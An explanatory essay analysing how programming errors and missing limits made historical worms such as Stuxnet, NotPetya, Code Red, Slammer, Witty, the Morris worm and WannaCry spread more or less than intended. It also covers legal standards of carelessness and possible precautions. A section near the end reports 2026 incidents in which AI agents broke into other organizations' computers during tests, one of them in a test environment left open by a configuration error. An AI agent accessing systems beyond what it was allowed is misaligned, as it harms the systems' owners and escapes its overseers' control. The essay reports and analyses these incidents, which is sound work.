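The surviving versions support her account of the additions. A version circulating by late 2007 spread only through project files for the Siemens software. The June 2009 version could also attack other Windows computers over a local network and tried to start from USB drives through a Windows feature that runs programs automatically. In March 2010 the authors replaced that method with an attack on an unpatched flaw, which started the worm as soon as someone viewed the drive's contents. In April they postponed the date on which spreading by USB drive would stop. These changes were deliberate, and authors worried mainly about escape would be unlikely to make them.

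The additions don't show that the authors expected infections in 155 countries, though. The March version accounts for 69 percent of the infections that Symantec traced, while the nearly identical April version spread much less. Symantec suggests that the March version may have started in a department with looser security, or that the small sample may be misleading. If the starting point made the difference, the authors could not have predicted the spread from the code alone. Virus Bulletin, drawing on research by the security company Kaspersky, says the worm spread so widely from the Iranian company Behpajooh, not from Natanz, and blames "errors and design flaws".

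The officials' reaction is the best part of Sanger's evidence. According to his sources, Obama asked whether to shut the program down and feared that the code could do damage outside the plant. The officials gave him only hedged answers and couldn't say how much the Iranians knew, which would be odd if they had planned for a worldwide outbreak. Such officials may well misunderstand how a worm works, but they are less likely to be wrong about whether its spread surprised them.

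The authors most likely accepted some infections outside the plant, strengthened the worm's ability to spread and misjudged how far it would go. Symantec similarly called the outside infections unintended side effects, but added that the attackers may have considered them necessary.

The wider spread did little direct damage, because the sabotage code didn't run on computers without the right controllers. Owners still had to clean their machines, and security researchers could study a secret weapon. Zetter thinks the uncontrolled spread led to the worm's discovery. Constantine objects that VirusBlokAda found it on computers in Iran, so its spread abroad didn't lead to its discovery. But the same changes presumably put it on more computers in Iran too. A version with a limit on chain length would have damaged the centrifuges just as much with far fewer unintended infections, and it might have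 stayed secret for longer.

### NotPetya

NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, was far more destructive to bystanders. It encrypted computers' disks and displayed a ransom demand. The Slovak security company ESET (2017) found that paying was useless because the attackers could not supply a working key. ESET attributed the malware to a group it called TeleBots, which had attacked Ukrainian organizations before and had shown little interest in collecting ransoms.

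The attackers had access to the update server for M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine, and sent its users a malicious update that installed itself. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread on its own by exploiting a Windows flaw and by logging in to other computers with passwords taken from the memory of infected ones.

ESET found that NotPetya used the Windows flaw only against addresses on the local network. But many companies join distant offices with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that lets computers in different countries communicate as if on one internal network. The foreign victims that ESET investigated had VPN links to branches or business partners in Ukraine, so the malware could reach them without leaving the internal network.

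NotPetya crippled multinational firms, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Paganini (2022), in *Russia-linked Sandworm continues to conduct attacks against Ukraine*, reports that it hit hundreds of companies and caused billions in damage, and attributes it to Unit 74455 of Russia's military intelligence service. The American and British governments had blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and the White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate. These attributions are useful for identifying who was responsible, but "reckless" describes an author who misjudged the spread and one who didn't care about it about equally well.

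ESET thought that NotPetya's authors had underestimated how far it would spread, and that it "went out of control". The restriction to local addresses gives this some support. WannaCry, a worm from the previous month, had used the same flaw against computers across the internet, and NotPetya's authors could have done the same if they had wanted to reach as many countries as possible.

The group's previous attack may also have misled them. In May 2017, ransomware called XData reached Ukrainian companies through M.E.Doc and moved between computers with stolen passwords. It infected few machines outside Ukraine, and ESET suspected it might have been a test. Anyone who used XData to predict NotPetya's reach would have underestimated it, because NotPetya had more ways to spread and arrived through an automatic update.

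But according to ESET, the attackers had broken into another Ukrainian software company between January and March 2017 and used its VPN links to enter the networks of several financial institutions. They therefore almost certainly knew that their malware might also spread between companies over such links. They also chose accounting software as their way in, and foreign firms with offices in Ukraine need to keep accounts there.

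Security Affairs describes an earlier worm the group used, Moonraker Petya, which ESET considered a likely predecessor of NotPetya. It could also make computers unbootable, but its ability to spread was limited and the attackers used it against only a few organizations. The group could therefore build a more contained worm, but it is unclear whether that worm could have done the same damage to Ukraine. NotPetya's greater ability to spread may simply reflect a larger target.

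Some of the foreign damage may have been intended, perhaps to frighten companies away from doing business in Ukraine. The code contains little evidence of this beyond its lack of any safeguard for foreign offices. An author with that aim might still have kept the restriction to local networks, since a worm that spread across the whole internet would have hit companies with no connection to Ukraine, including Russian ones.

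It seems most likely that NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine because the attackers didn't care whether it did, though they may also have underestimated the scale of the damage. They could have foreseen that it would hit some foreign companies, even if they didn't foresee billions in damage. Keeping the malware inside Ukraine would have prevented most of the harm to networks abroad, but it would not have protected the Ukrainian companies, whose computers the attackers meant to destroy.

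### Ranking the three by the evidence of error

The evidence of error is strongest for the Xerox worm, although the exact cause is still a guess. Shoch and Hupp meant the worm to occupy a few machines, but it seized and crashed about 100. They reported the failure themselves, though they could have written only about their successes.

Stuxnet's authors had a strong reason not to want it to spread so widely, because its exposure threatened a secret operation that was still under way. This supports the view that they misjudged how far it would spread, but there is almost no technical evidence for the specific coding error in Sanger's report.

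The case that the spread was an error is weakest for NotPetya. Its reach abroad brought the attackers unwelcome attention but didn't spoil the attack on Ukraine, and none of them has publicly explained what they expected. ESET's judgment that they underestimated the spread is reasonable. But it rests mainly on the group's focus on Ukraine and the local restriction in the code, and attackers who didn't care what happened abroad could have written the same program.

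## Errors that slowed or stopped a spread

Stuxnet and NotPetya spread further than their authors probably wanted, but many programming errors slow or stop a worm instead. In a worm that picks its targets at random, these errors often affect the random-number generator, the formula that produces the addresses. It computes each number from the one before, so the starting value, called the seed, determines the whole sequence, even though the numbers look random. Code Red, Slammer and Witty each had a fault in this part of the code. One of these faults nearly stopped its worm, while another made almost no difference.

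### Code Red's shared list

The first version of Code Red began to spread on 12 July 2001. According to *Code-Red Worms*, by the internet traffic research group CAIDA, it used the same seed on every machine, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order.

Suppose a network has 1,000 addresses, 100 of them belonging to vulnerable hosts, and each copy of a worm works through the same list of addresses at one a minute. The original copy finds its first victim at the eighth address. The new copy starts at the first address while the original moves on to the ninth, so it stays eight addresses behind and only tries addresses the original has already tried. The same is true of every later copy. However many hosts the worm infects, only the original finds new ones, at a rate of about one every ten minutes.

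If each copy has its own seed, it searches in a different order and finds its own victims. The growth equation then gives a very different result.

| Minutes after release | Infected hosts, same seed | Infected hosts, different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 4 | 17 |
| 50 | 6 | 60 |
| 100 | 11 | almost 100 |

Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red: a case study*, found that each copy of the first version of the Code Red worm ran 100 threads, each of which used a fixed seed to generate a list of addresses to attack. The 100 seeds were the same on every host, so every copy worked through the same 100 lists. The researchers were monitoring a block of 16.7 million addresses and noticed that infected machines all tried the same 23 of them. When they rebuilt the generator from the worm's code, it produced the same 23 addresses, all near the start of their lists.

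The first three machines to probe the monitored block did not appear on any of the shared lists, so the worm could not have found them by itself. Moore, Shannon and Brown concluded that whoever released the worm had planted it on them. Two of the machines seemed to be in the United States and one in China, which doesn't show where the author was.

The fault did help the worm reinfect machines. Restarting a machine removed Code Red from memory, but CAIDA notes that an unpatched machine was likely to be infected again, because each new copy went through the same addresses from the beginning.

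A version with a varying seed appeared on the morning of 19 July. It infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, and over 2,000 a minute at its peak. Moore and colleagues put its doubling time at 37 minutes, which is probably a mistake. Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted the growth equation to the outbreak with a growth rate, K, of 1.6 per hour, which means doubling every 26 minutes. Thirty-seven minutes is roughly 1/K, the average time an infected host needed to infect one other.

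CAIDA says the two versions differed only in the seed. Staniford and colleagues list different payloads, defacing web pages for the first and flooding the White House website for the second, but neither affects which addresses the worm tries. The two releases exploited the same flaw with much the same code, a week apart, so they come close to a controlled experiment on a programming error. The original did very little damage, while the corrected version and its successors, including the unrelated Code Red II, cost an estimated $2.6 billion.

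The correction also harmed devices that the worm could not infect. Some routers, modems and printers with built-in web pages for changing their settings crashed or restarted when Code Red sent them its attack.

Staniford and colleagues also blame a bug for the worm's failure to keep spreading after the 19th of each month. CAIDA says the author programmed it to stop, which is more convincing because the code scheduled the flood against the White House website to begin on the 20th.

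### Slammer's faulty generator

Slammer had good seeds and a bad generator. According to Moore and colleagues, its author meant to use a formula popularized by Microsoft, which turns each number x into the next number x':

x' = (214013·x + 2531011) mod 2^32

The last part means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 2^32. With these constants, the formula produces all 4.3 billion possible addresses before repeating.

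Two mistakes changed the constant that the worm added. The author was trying to keep zero bytes out of the code, because they can cut short an attack of this kind. The number 2,531,011 contains a zero byte when stored in 32 bits, but its negative doesn't. Moore and colleagues think the author planned to store the negative and subtract it, which is the same as adding the original number. Negating a binary number means inverting every bit and then adding 1. The author apparently forgot to add the 1, which gave −2,531,012, and then had the worm add this number instead of subtracting it.

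The other mistake was failing to clear a register, a small storage slot in the processor. Programmers often set a register to zero by combining it with itself using an instruction called XOR, which gives 0 wherever two digits match. Slammer's author used OR instead, which gives 1 if either digit is 1 and so left the register unchanged. It still held a memory address left over from SQL Server, and the worm mixed that address into its constant.

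*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* counts three bugs because it lists the forgotten 1 and the wrong addition separately.

These mistakes made the constant always a multiple of 4. Multiplying a number by 214,013 or adding a multiple of 4 doesn't change its remainder when divided by 4, so every number a copy generated had the same remainder as its seed. Because of how the computer stores an address, the first of the address's four parts also had this remainder. A copy that started with an address beginning with 5 could go on to addresses beginning with 1, 9 or 13, but never 6 or 7.

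An example with only 16 addresses, numbered 0 to 15, shows the effect. The worm picks each address by multiplying the previous one by 5, adding 3 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 0, it tries 3, 2, 13, 4 and so on until it has tried all 16. If it adds 4 instead of 3, a copy that starts from 0 cycles through only 4, 8, 12 and 0. A copy that starts from 1 alternates between 9 and 1, and one that starts from 3 stays on 3.

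By the same arithmetic, a copy of Slammer could reach at most a quarter of all addresses, and the average copy could reach about a sixth if every seed was equally likely. The forgotten 1 is enough to explain this, because including it would have made the constant odd, and this formula reaches every address with any odd constant. The wrong addition and the uncleared register would then have been harmless.

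Slammer still spread almost as if its generator worked, because each copy seeded the generator with the number of milliseconds since its host had started. In the example with 16 addresses, a random seed has a 4 in 16 chance of falling in the loop of 0, 4, 8 and 12, but only a 1 in 16 chance of being 3. But a copy in the loop tries each of its addresses once every four attempts, while a copy stuck on 3 tries it every time. These two effects cancel out, so across many copies every address receives the same average number of attempts.

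Moore and colleagues found this was also true of the real worm. Without varied seeds, it could not have reached large parts of the internet, however many hosts it infected. Weaver and colleagues judged that the bugs "did not limit spread much".

Because of bugs in Slammer's random number generator, many copies never scanned their own local network, which probably delayed infections inside some sites. The bugs also made it harder to find infected machines and warn their owners. With earlier worms, researchers could watch one large block of addresses and list every machine that probed it, but many copies of Slammer would never probe a given block. A corrected generator might have sped up the spread slightly, but it would also have made the cleanup easier.

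### The addresses Witty never tried

Witty used the same random number formula as Slammer, with the right constants, yet it never tried about a tenth of all addresses. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, traced this to the way the worm built each address. It joined the first 16 bits of one random number to the first 16 bits of the next, although a single number would have served as an address.

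The author probably did this because the computer scientist Donald Knuth had shown that the leading digits from such a generator are more random than the last ones. Kumar and colleagues think the author took this result out of context. A worm needs every address to come up eventually, but it doesn't need especially good randomness.

Joining parts of successive numbers can make a generator miss some addresses, as happens with the 16-address generator that adds 3. Each of its numbers has four binary digits. Joining the first two digits of each number to the first two of the next also produces a sequence of 16 addresses, but 0, 5, 10 and 15 appear twice, and 1, 6, 11 and 12 never appear.

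Kumar and colleagues worked from a disassembly, a readable version of the worm's machine code, and ran the generator through its entire cycle. They found that 431,554,560 addresses, or 10.05 percent, could never come up. An equal number of addresses came up twice, and none came up more often.

They compared this with data from a network telescope, which records traffic sent to unused addresses. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, the one in this study covered 0.4 percent of all valid addresses. It had recorded 12,451 infected addresses in 75 minutes, including 1,409 that Witty tried twice in each cycle and 404 that it should never have tried.

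Twelve of those 404 appeared within ten seconds of the release, so they were probably on a list of targets the author had prepared. Others probably ran security products that examined all the traffic on a network connection, and were infected by a packet addressed to another machine. The rest may have had more than one address, or an address that changed.

These figures give a rough estimate of 1,000 machines saved by the error. As many addresses came up twice as never came up, and by the end of the recording Witty had infected most of the vulnerable machines at the addresses it tried twice. The addresses it missed therefore probably had about 1,400 vulnerable machines, of which about 1,000 escaped. Since Witty destroyed data, a corrected version would have damaged about 8 percent more machines. Contrary to some accounts, Witty didn't infect quite every vulnerable host.

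A separate bug may have exposed the machine that started the outbreak. One machine sent Witty packets only to addresses whose second half repeated the first, such as 10.20.10.20. Kumar and colleagues concluded that it was running a poorly tested tool for launching the worm. The tool's random attacks apparently infected no machines, so the outbreak must have started from the prepared list. The researchers gave the machine's address to law enforcement.

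### Parts of the Morris worm that never worked

The Morris worm's routine for attacking local networks could not succeed, because it stopped as soon as it recognized a network as local. Eichin and Rochlis suspected that the same bug disabled the worm's attack on networks beyond a gateway, because the addresses used in that attack may all have been on local networks.

The worm also skipped some machines it could have infected. Before certain attacks, it tested whether a host accepted remote logins or commands, and skipped hosts that didn't. This saved time on machines that didn't run Unix, but it also missed mail servers that refused such connections and still had the sendmail flaw. After an attack by mail, the worm waited only two minutes for its first program to connect back. Many busy sites processed their mail in batches at intervals of half an hour or more, so the program often connected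 too late.

About one in 15 copies of the Morris worm was supposed to send a single byte to a machine at Berkeley, but none did, because the code opened a TCP connection and then used an instruction meant for UDP. Eichin and Rochlis could not explain the message's purpose, and nobody has found a program at Berkeley that would have received it. If Morris planned to use it to count infections, the bug may have deprived him of an early warning.

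If the attack on local networks had worked, the worm would have infected more machines at each site. It would also have sent more copies to already infected machines, where the faulty reinfection check would have let even more copies build up.

### The web address that halted WannaCry

The WannaCry worm began to spread on 12 May 2017. It encrypted files, demanded a ransom and disrupted hospitals across England. Before encrypting files or spreading further, each copy tried to contact a web address that was a long string of random-looking letters. It quit if it got an answer and otherwise carried on. Nobody had registered the address, so at first the worm ran normally.

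That afternoon the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it for about ten dollars. He routinely registered addresses he found in malware to count the machines that contacted them, and only learned later that he had stopped the worm. New copies that could reach the address quit immediately. The registration did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and copies on networks that blocked the address kept running.

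Hutchins thought the check was meant to detect researchers. Some test environments answer requests for any web address, even one that doesn't exist, to keep malware running. An answer from an unregistered address is therefore a sign that the program is being studied. Hutchins pointed out that Necurs, an earlier piece of malware, did something similar with several randomly generated addresses. WannaCry used a single fixed address, so registering it made every copy behave as if it were in a test environment. If this explanation is right, the code worked as written, but its author failed to foresee what would happen if somebody registered the address.

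Others thought the check was an off switch that the authors could use if the worm got out of control. If so, the limit worked, although a stranger used it. Hutchins's explanation, that the check was meant to detect researchers, seems somewhat more likely, since anyone who read the code could have operated an off switch. But a single fixed address was also a poor way to detect researchers, and the authors have never explained the check.

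Without the check, WannaCry would almost certainly have infected more machines, but how many more is unclear because owners were also rushing to install the patch. Altered copies without the check appeared within days, but none caused an outbreak as large.

### Why famous cases can't show how often errors increase harm

Worms that fail early are rarely recorded, so errors that increase harm look more common than they are, and the difference could be large.

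Records of flawed worms can overstate how often errors increase harm, because the more harmful worms cause visible trouble and are more likely to be recorded. Suppose people release 2,100 flawed worms, and the flaws make 100 of them more harmful and 2,000 less harmful. If researchers record half of the first group but only one in 40 of the second, the record will contain 50 worms of each kind. Errors will then seem as likely to increase harm as to reduce it, although fewer than 5 percent increased it. The real proportions are unknown because nobody has counted the failures.

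Errors that reduced the harm are easy to miss, even in famous worms. When a network collapses, investigators look for the cause, but few people ask why an outbreak wasn't 8 percent larger. Finding the gap in Witty's addresses required running through billions of numbers. The faults in Slammer's generator attracted attention partly because they interfered with researchers' measurements.

Errors are still a cause for concern, however. If a worm fails to spread, its author can fix it and try again, and somebody fixed Code Red within a week. An author whose worm spreads too well usually can't stop it. A few serious accidents may also do more harm than hundreds of failed worms would have done had they worked. The famous cases are good evidence of how much harm an error can add, but not of how often this happens.

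### The cases compared

The last column estimates what would have happened if the author had corrected only the fault in that row.

| Case | Kind of fault | Harm from a corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox PARC worm | Probably a missing limit: no check for damaged copies | Almost none |
| Morris worm, reinfection check | Wrong estimate and coding errors | Far less, though it might have infected more machines |
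| Morris worm, attack on local networks | Coding error | More |
| Code Red, first version | Coding error: the same seeds on every host | Far more, as the corrected version showed |
| Slammer, speed | Missing limit, perhaps deliberate | Far less |
| Slammer, address generator | Coding errors | About the same |
| Blaster | Wrong estimate of the effect of guessing the Windows version | Fewer restarts, but a faster spread |
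| Welchia | Missing limit on speed | Far less |
| Witty | Coding error: misuse of the generator's output | About 8 percent more machines damaged |
| Sasser | Unclear: the attack crashed a Windows service | Probably less disruption |
| Stuxnet | Wrong estimate: limits on spread were too loose | Less outside the plant, the same inside |
| Deutsche Telekom outage | Missing limit on scanning | Far less in Germany |
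| WannaCry | Wrong estimate, or an off switch that worked | More |
| NotPetya | Missing limit, probably through indifference | Far less abroad, about the same in Ukraine |
| LiteLLM malware (not a worm) | Coding error: it kept restarting itself | Fewer crashes, but probably more theft |

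## What makes a release careless, and which precautions would have helped

Knowing which error made a program more harmful isn't enough to judge how much its author is to blame. A program might have no limit on how fast it spreads because its author never thought about network congestion, thought about it and took the chance, or wanted to cause it.

A release is careless if the author releases a program without the tests or limits that its foreseeable effects warranted. An effect is foreseeable if a competent programmer in the author's position could have discovered it beforehand with some arithmetic or a short trial. Slammer's effect on networks was foreseeable, since someone had already seen Litchfield's code use most of a fast switch's capacity in five seconds.

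In a pure accident, the author took reasonable precautions and something else went wrong. The Xerox worm comes close, because Shoch and Hupp had the users' consent, kept the worm away from disks and gave it a stop message. A reckless author knows the risk and takes it, and a malicious one wants the harm. To tell carelessness from recklessness, we need evidence of what the author knew, such as an earlier warning or a trial that went badly.

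### How Cornell judged Morris

Cornell's commission called the release of the Morris worm "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and said it amounted to "reckless disregard", according to Tech Insider. The commission also concluded that the worm was neither the work of a genius nor the act of a criminal, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The commission's two phrases are not quite consistent if recklessness means taking a known risk, because someone who ignored the consequences may never have thought about them. The commission itself suggested that Morris may have been too absorbed in his creation to consider its effects, which would be carelessness rather than recklessness.

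The facts in the Second Circuit's opinion give some support for calling Morris reckless and some for calling him careless. He knew that many copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, which was one reason he wrote the reinfection check. But he thought he had prevented that harm, and an author who trusts a bad precaution is careless rather than reckless. The 1-in-7 setting complicates this because he weakened the check on purpose, though he apparently expected this to do little harm. On balance he seems to have been seriously careless, because he knew the danger, the machines belonged to other people, and there is no sign that he ever tested the code meant to protect them.

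### What the appeals court decided

In 1989, the General Accounting Office told Congress that no federal statute specifically made it a crime to release a virus, so prosecutors had to rely on other laws. They charged Morris under a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The provision covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby did damage or blocked their use, causing a loss of at least $1,000.

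Morris argued on appeal that the word "intentionally" covered both the access and the damage. The government replied that a comma separated the two, so the word covered only the access. The Second Circuit found the comma inconclusive and looked at the law's history. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986, Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access. The Senate wanted the stricter word to protect people who opened someone else's files by mistake.

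Morris plausibly answered that other parts of the law mentioned the offender's state of mind twice only because they set two different standards. But the 1984 version had repeated the same standard, which weakened his argument. A House committee's description of the new offense as "malicious damage" also gave him some support. The court acknowledged such passages but found the wording and structure of the law more persuasive.

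Morris also argued that he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and so had at most exceeded the access he was allowed. The court rejected this too, because he had used the mail and finger programs to get into other computers rather than to send mail or look up users, and the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

The trial court put Morris on probation for three years, fined him $10,050, and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service and pay for his own supervision. Doug McIlroy, one of the developers of Unix, was a character witness at the trial. In a message quoted by G (2017), McIlroy recalled that the judge had urged the prosecution to settle for a misdemeanor, and let the felony charge stand only after more senior Justice Department officials had backed it. Spafford, who had analyzed the worm in 1988, later told Computerwoche that the penalty was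 probably too harsh and that Morris should be considered for a pardon.

### How US law grades damage now

Congress has since divided the offense into three. The table gives the maximum prison terms for a first offense under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| What prosecutors must prove | Maximum term |
|---|---|
| The offender knowingly sent the code and intended the damage | 10 years |
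| The offender intended the access and was reckless about the damage | 5 years |
| The offender intended the access, and it caused damage and loss | 1 year |

The two longer terms apply only if the offense caused at least one of six listed harms, which include a threat to public safety, damage to ten or more computers, and losses totaling $5,000 within a year. Otherwise the maximum is one year. A runaway worm would nearly always cause at least one of these harms. The Department of Justice's *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2015) points out that a worm could reach the $5,000 threshold by causing a dollar of loss on each of 5,000 computers. A worm that only clogs machines also does "damage" in the legal sense, because the term includes making a system unavailable.

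Under this law, Morris's case would depend on whether he was reckless or only careless, a question the court could skip in 1991. He would face up to five years in prison if a jury found him reckless, but a misdemeanor conviction if it found him only careless. Spafford thought a misdemeanor might have been the better result.

The lowest grade covers both carelessness and pure accident. The manual calls it negligent damage in one place and damage done "accidentally or negligently" in another, and the statute requires no fault beyond the intentional access. Two authors who broke into computers with worms, one well tested and the other untested, would therefore be guilty of the same offense if neither was reckless. Testing might still affect whether they were charged, since prosecutors are supposed to consider the likelihood and extent of harm under Department of Justice policy.

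### Does "just a bug" excuse too much?

Morris deliberately made the worm hard to find and kill, and he released it from MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. His defenders called it "merely a complicated software experiment gone bad", according to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*. One could object that blaming a bug lets him off too lightly, because breaking into other people's computers is malicious in itself. The commission rejected a similar excuse, that the worm had at least made people take security more seriously, remarking that society doesn't condone burglary on those grounds.

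But whether Morris meant to get in and whether he meant to do damage are separate questions. A burglar who accidentally starts a fire is guilty of burglary and responsible for the fire, but isn't an arsonist. A 1996 Senate report on the law likewise said that intruders who cause significant loss deserve punishment "even when the damage caused is not intentional". Calling the runaway copying a bug therefore affects only how seriously to treat the damage, and doesn't excuse the break-in.

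The break-in matters to the question of carelessness because an author who enters computers without permission needs to take more precautions. Morris couldn't ask the machines' owners what might go wrong, as Shoch and Hupp could, and he had no way of knowing what each computer was doing when the worm arrived. The court listed military installations and medical research facilities among the affected sites.

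### When nobody intended the break-in

The law is harder to apply to AI agents. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) compares these incidents with the Morris worm and reports a general view that the companies probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, partly because no human decided to break in. Morris intended to access the computers but not to damage them, while the companies seem to have intended neither. A law that depends on intentional access can fail to cover a very careless release.

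Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might break in. After several incidents, Kajunju thinks, another would be at least "knowing". This is a strong argument that later incidents were foreseeable, and that a company was therefore careless or worse if it took no new precautions. It is a weaker argument about intent, because a company can know that an agent might break in without wanting it to.

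A better comparison for carelessness comes from Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), he says that a tiger's owner is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked, even if the owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone. But he wasn't sure that the AI models were like tigers in unlocked cages.

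Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to the most detailed description, a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable safeguards if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a test for carelessness, so the bill would remove the need to show that anybody intended the access.

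Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that Congress should go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm even when it was not at fault, as in a pure accident. Courts would no longer have to work out what the developer knew, which is often the hardest part.

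### Which precautions would have worked

An author who doesn't want to do harm can test a program on an isolated network, limit the number of copies or how fast they spread, set an expiry date, or build in a stop signal. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each precaution would have worked against the known failures.

| Precaution | Would probably have caught | Would probably have missed |
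|---|---|---|
| Trial on an isolated network | Morris worm, Slammer, Blaster, LiteLLM malware | Xerox worm, Stuxnet, NotPetya, Deutsche Telekom outage |
| Cap on copies | Morris worm, LiteLLM malware, Stuxnet | Slammer, if the cap was per machine |
| Cap on speed | Slammer, Welchia, Deutsche Telekom outage | Stuxnet, NotPetya |
| Expiry date | Some of Slammer's later traffic | The first hours of any fast worm |
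| Stop signal | Part of the Morris worm's damage | Slammer, LiteLLM malware |

### What a small trial misses

Someone called Morris an idiot for not testing the worm on an isolated network. McIlroy replied on the mailing list that such a test would have "proved" the worm safe, because the network would have gone quiet once every host was infected. He added, only half joking, that Cornell should have punished Morris for his poor grasp of exponentials.

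A test on a closed network reveals little if it only tracks which machines are infected, because that number soon stops rising, whatever the copies are doing to the machines. Counting the copies on each machine would have revealed more, but only with enough machines.

If Morris had tested the worm on two machines, each copy would have had only one target. Copies remembered the hosts they had infected and left them alone for 12 hours, so each could have sent its target only one new copy. If that took ten minutes, six new copies would have arrived each hour, and on average fewer than one would have skipped the check for an existing copy. After eight hours, the two machines would have had about seven extra copies between them, even if the rest of the check worked perfectly. A tester who stopped after an hour would probably have seen one extra copy or none.

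In a trial on a dozen machines, each new copy would have 11 targets. If copies were delivered at the same rate as in the earlier model, they would at first multiply about as fast, doubling in less than an hour. An overnight trial would therefore almost certainly have exposed the problem.

A test on one computer would have revealed Slammer's problem, because a single copy could flood a network. It is less clear that the same test would have exposed Welchia's, because one infected machine sent only about 100 pings a second, which looks harmless until it is multiplied by the number of machines on the network. Blaster's crashes would have appeared as soon as its author tested it against a computer running the other version of Windows.

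A test can reveal only problems that occur on the test network. Kaye had no reason to try his version of Mirai on a router that it couldn't infect, and a test of NotPetya on one company's network would not have included links to other companies. The test network also has to be isolated. According to Techdirt, Anthropic told AI models that everything around them was a simulation, but a configuration error had left the test environment open.

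Testing does not always reduce harm. Every copy of the first version of Code Red tried the same addresses. A trial on a few machines could have shown its author this error, and the corrected version did far more damage. Testing helps a program work as its author intends, so it protects other people only if the author wants to avoid harming them.

### Caps on copies and speed

A working cap on the number of copies per machine would have prevented most of the damage from the Morris worm, whose reinfection check was meant to serve as a cap but was badly designed. A cap on the total number of copies is harder to enforce because the copies normally have to communicate to keep count. The Xerox worm's copies did communicate, but the cap still failed because the count left out crashed copies.

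A simpler precaution, which needs no communication between copies, is to limit both how many copies each one makes and how many generations there can be. Suppose the first copy is numbered zero, each copy can make at most three others numbered one higher than itself, and copies numbered five make none. The total is then at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243, or 364, and this cap would have held even if the reinfection check had failed completely. A few hundred copies would have been plenty to demonstrate weak security, which was apparently Morris's aim. Stuxnet had something like the limit on copies per parent, but no limit on generations.

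A speed cap would have prevented more of the damage in the best-known cases than any other single precaution, because it would have kept Slammer and Welchia from jamming networks. It would also have made Morris's estimate less dangerous, since slower copies reinfect machines less often. But a speed cap doesn't stop a program from spreading to places its author didn't intend.

### Expiry dates and stop signals

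An expiry date helps only if it comes before most of the harm. The Morris worm made the Utah machine unusable in 77 minutes, and Slammer infected nearly everything it could in ten. A one-day limit would have reduced the cleanup in both cases but would not have prevented the worst hours. Welchia's expiry date was more than four months after its release, and the March version of Stuxnet had more than two years to run. These dates show that an author thought about stopping the code, but they don't show much care about what it did before then.

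A stop signal is more flexible because the author can use it as soon as something goes wrong. Morris realized on the first night that his worm was out of control, so a signal might have saved many machines. But it would have had to cross the same disrupted network that delayed his warning, and machines overloaded with copies of the worm might have been slow to respond. Slammer's author would have had only a few minutes to notice the problem and react.

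A worm would be easier to stop if each copy shut down unless it regularly received permission to continue, because a clogged network would then stop the worm instead of blocking the stop signal. WannaCry did the opposite and kept spreading when it got no answer from the web domain it checked. An author who wants to keep defenders from stopping a worm has a reason to avoid both permission and stop signals, since defenders could block the first or fake the second. Morris weakened his worm's reinfection check because he worried that defenders would fake the sign of an existing infection.

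### ANIMAL, a program that stopped when in doubt

In *The Animal Episode*, John Walker describes a self-copying program he released in January 1975, which apparently did no lasting harm. Walker worked with a large UNIVAC computer at an American engineering company. He had written a popular game called ANIMAL, which tried to guess what animal the player was thinking of, and he was tired of mailing tapes to everyone who wanted a copy. So he wrote PERVADE, a routine that ran during the game and copied it into every directory the player could use.

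Somebody had to play ANIMAL before it could spread, and people carried it between computers on tape, so it was not a worm. It still traveled quickly. When a user with special privileges played the game, it copied itself into the system library, where everybody could run it. About a week after Walker released it in San Francisco, it was well established on a company computer near Washington, and within about a month it had reached many other UNIVAC sites.

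Walker had limited how much harm the game could do on each computer. PERVADE copied the game into a directory only if the directory had no copy or an older one, which it replaced, so copies did not pile up and fill the disk. It also checked that it wasn't overwriting an unrelated program with the same name. It exploited no security flaw. Walker had thought of versions that would have filled a system's storage, PERVADE SQUARED and PERVADE FACTORIAL, but never released them.

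However, Walker set no limit on where the game could go and gave it no expiry date or stop signal. It also had a side effect he doesn't seem to have expected. On UNIVAC computers, typing the name of a directory ran the program most recently placed there, so engineers who tried to start a thermal design program this way were often asked to think of an animal instead. Walker says managers were amused, but his is the only account here, and he wrote it ten years later. He did send *Scientific American* the code and a record from the time.

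ANIMAL stopped spreading in 1976, when UNIVAC released an operating system that changed the format of the tables PERVADE read. PERVADE could not interpret the new tables, so it found no suitable directory and made no more copies, though the game still worked. The spread ended partly by luck, since UNIVAC had designed the change before Walker wrote PERVADE, and a programmer could easily have updated the routine. Walker's caution also helped, because PERVADE did nothing when its checks failed, whereas a copy of the Morris worm kept running when its check failed.

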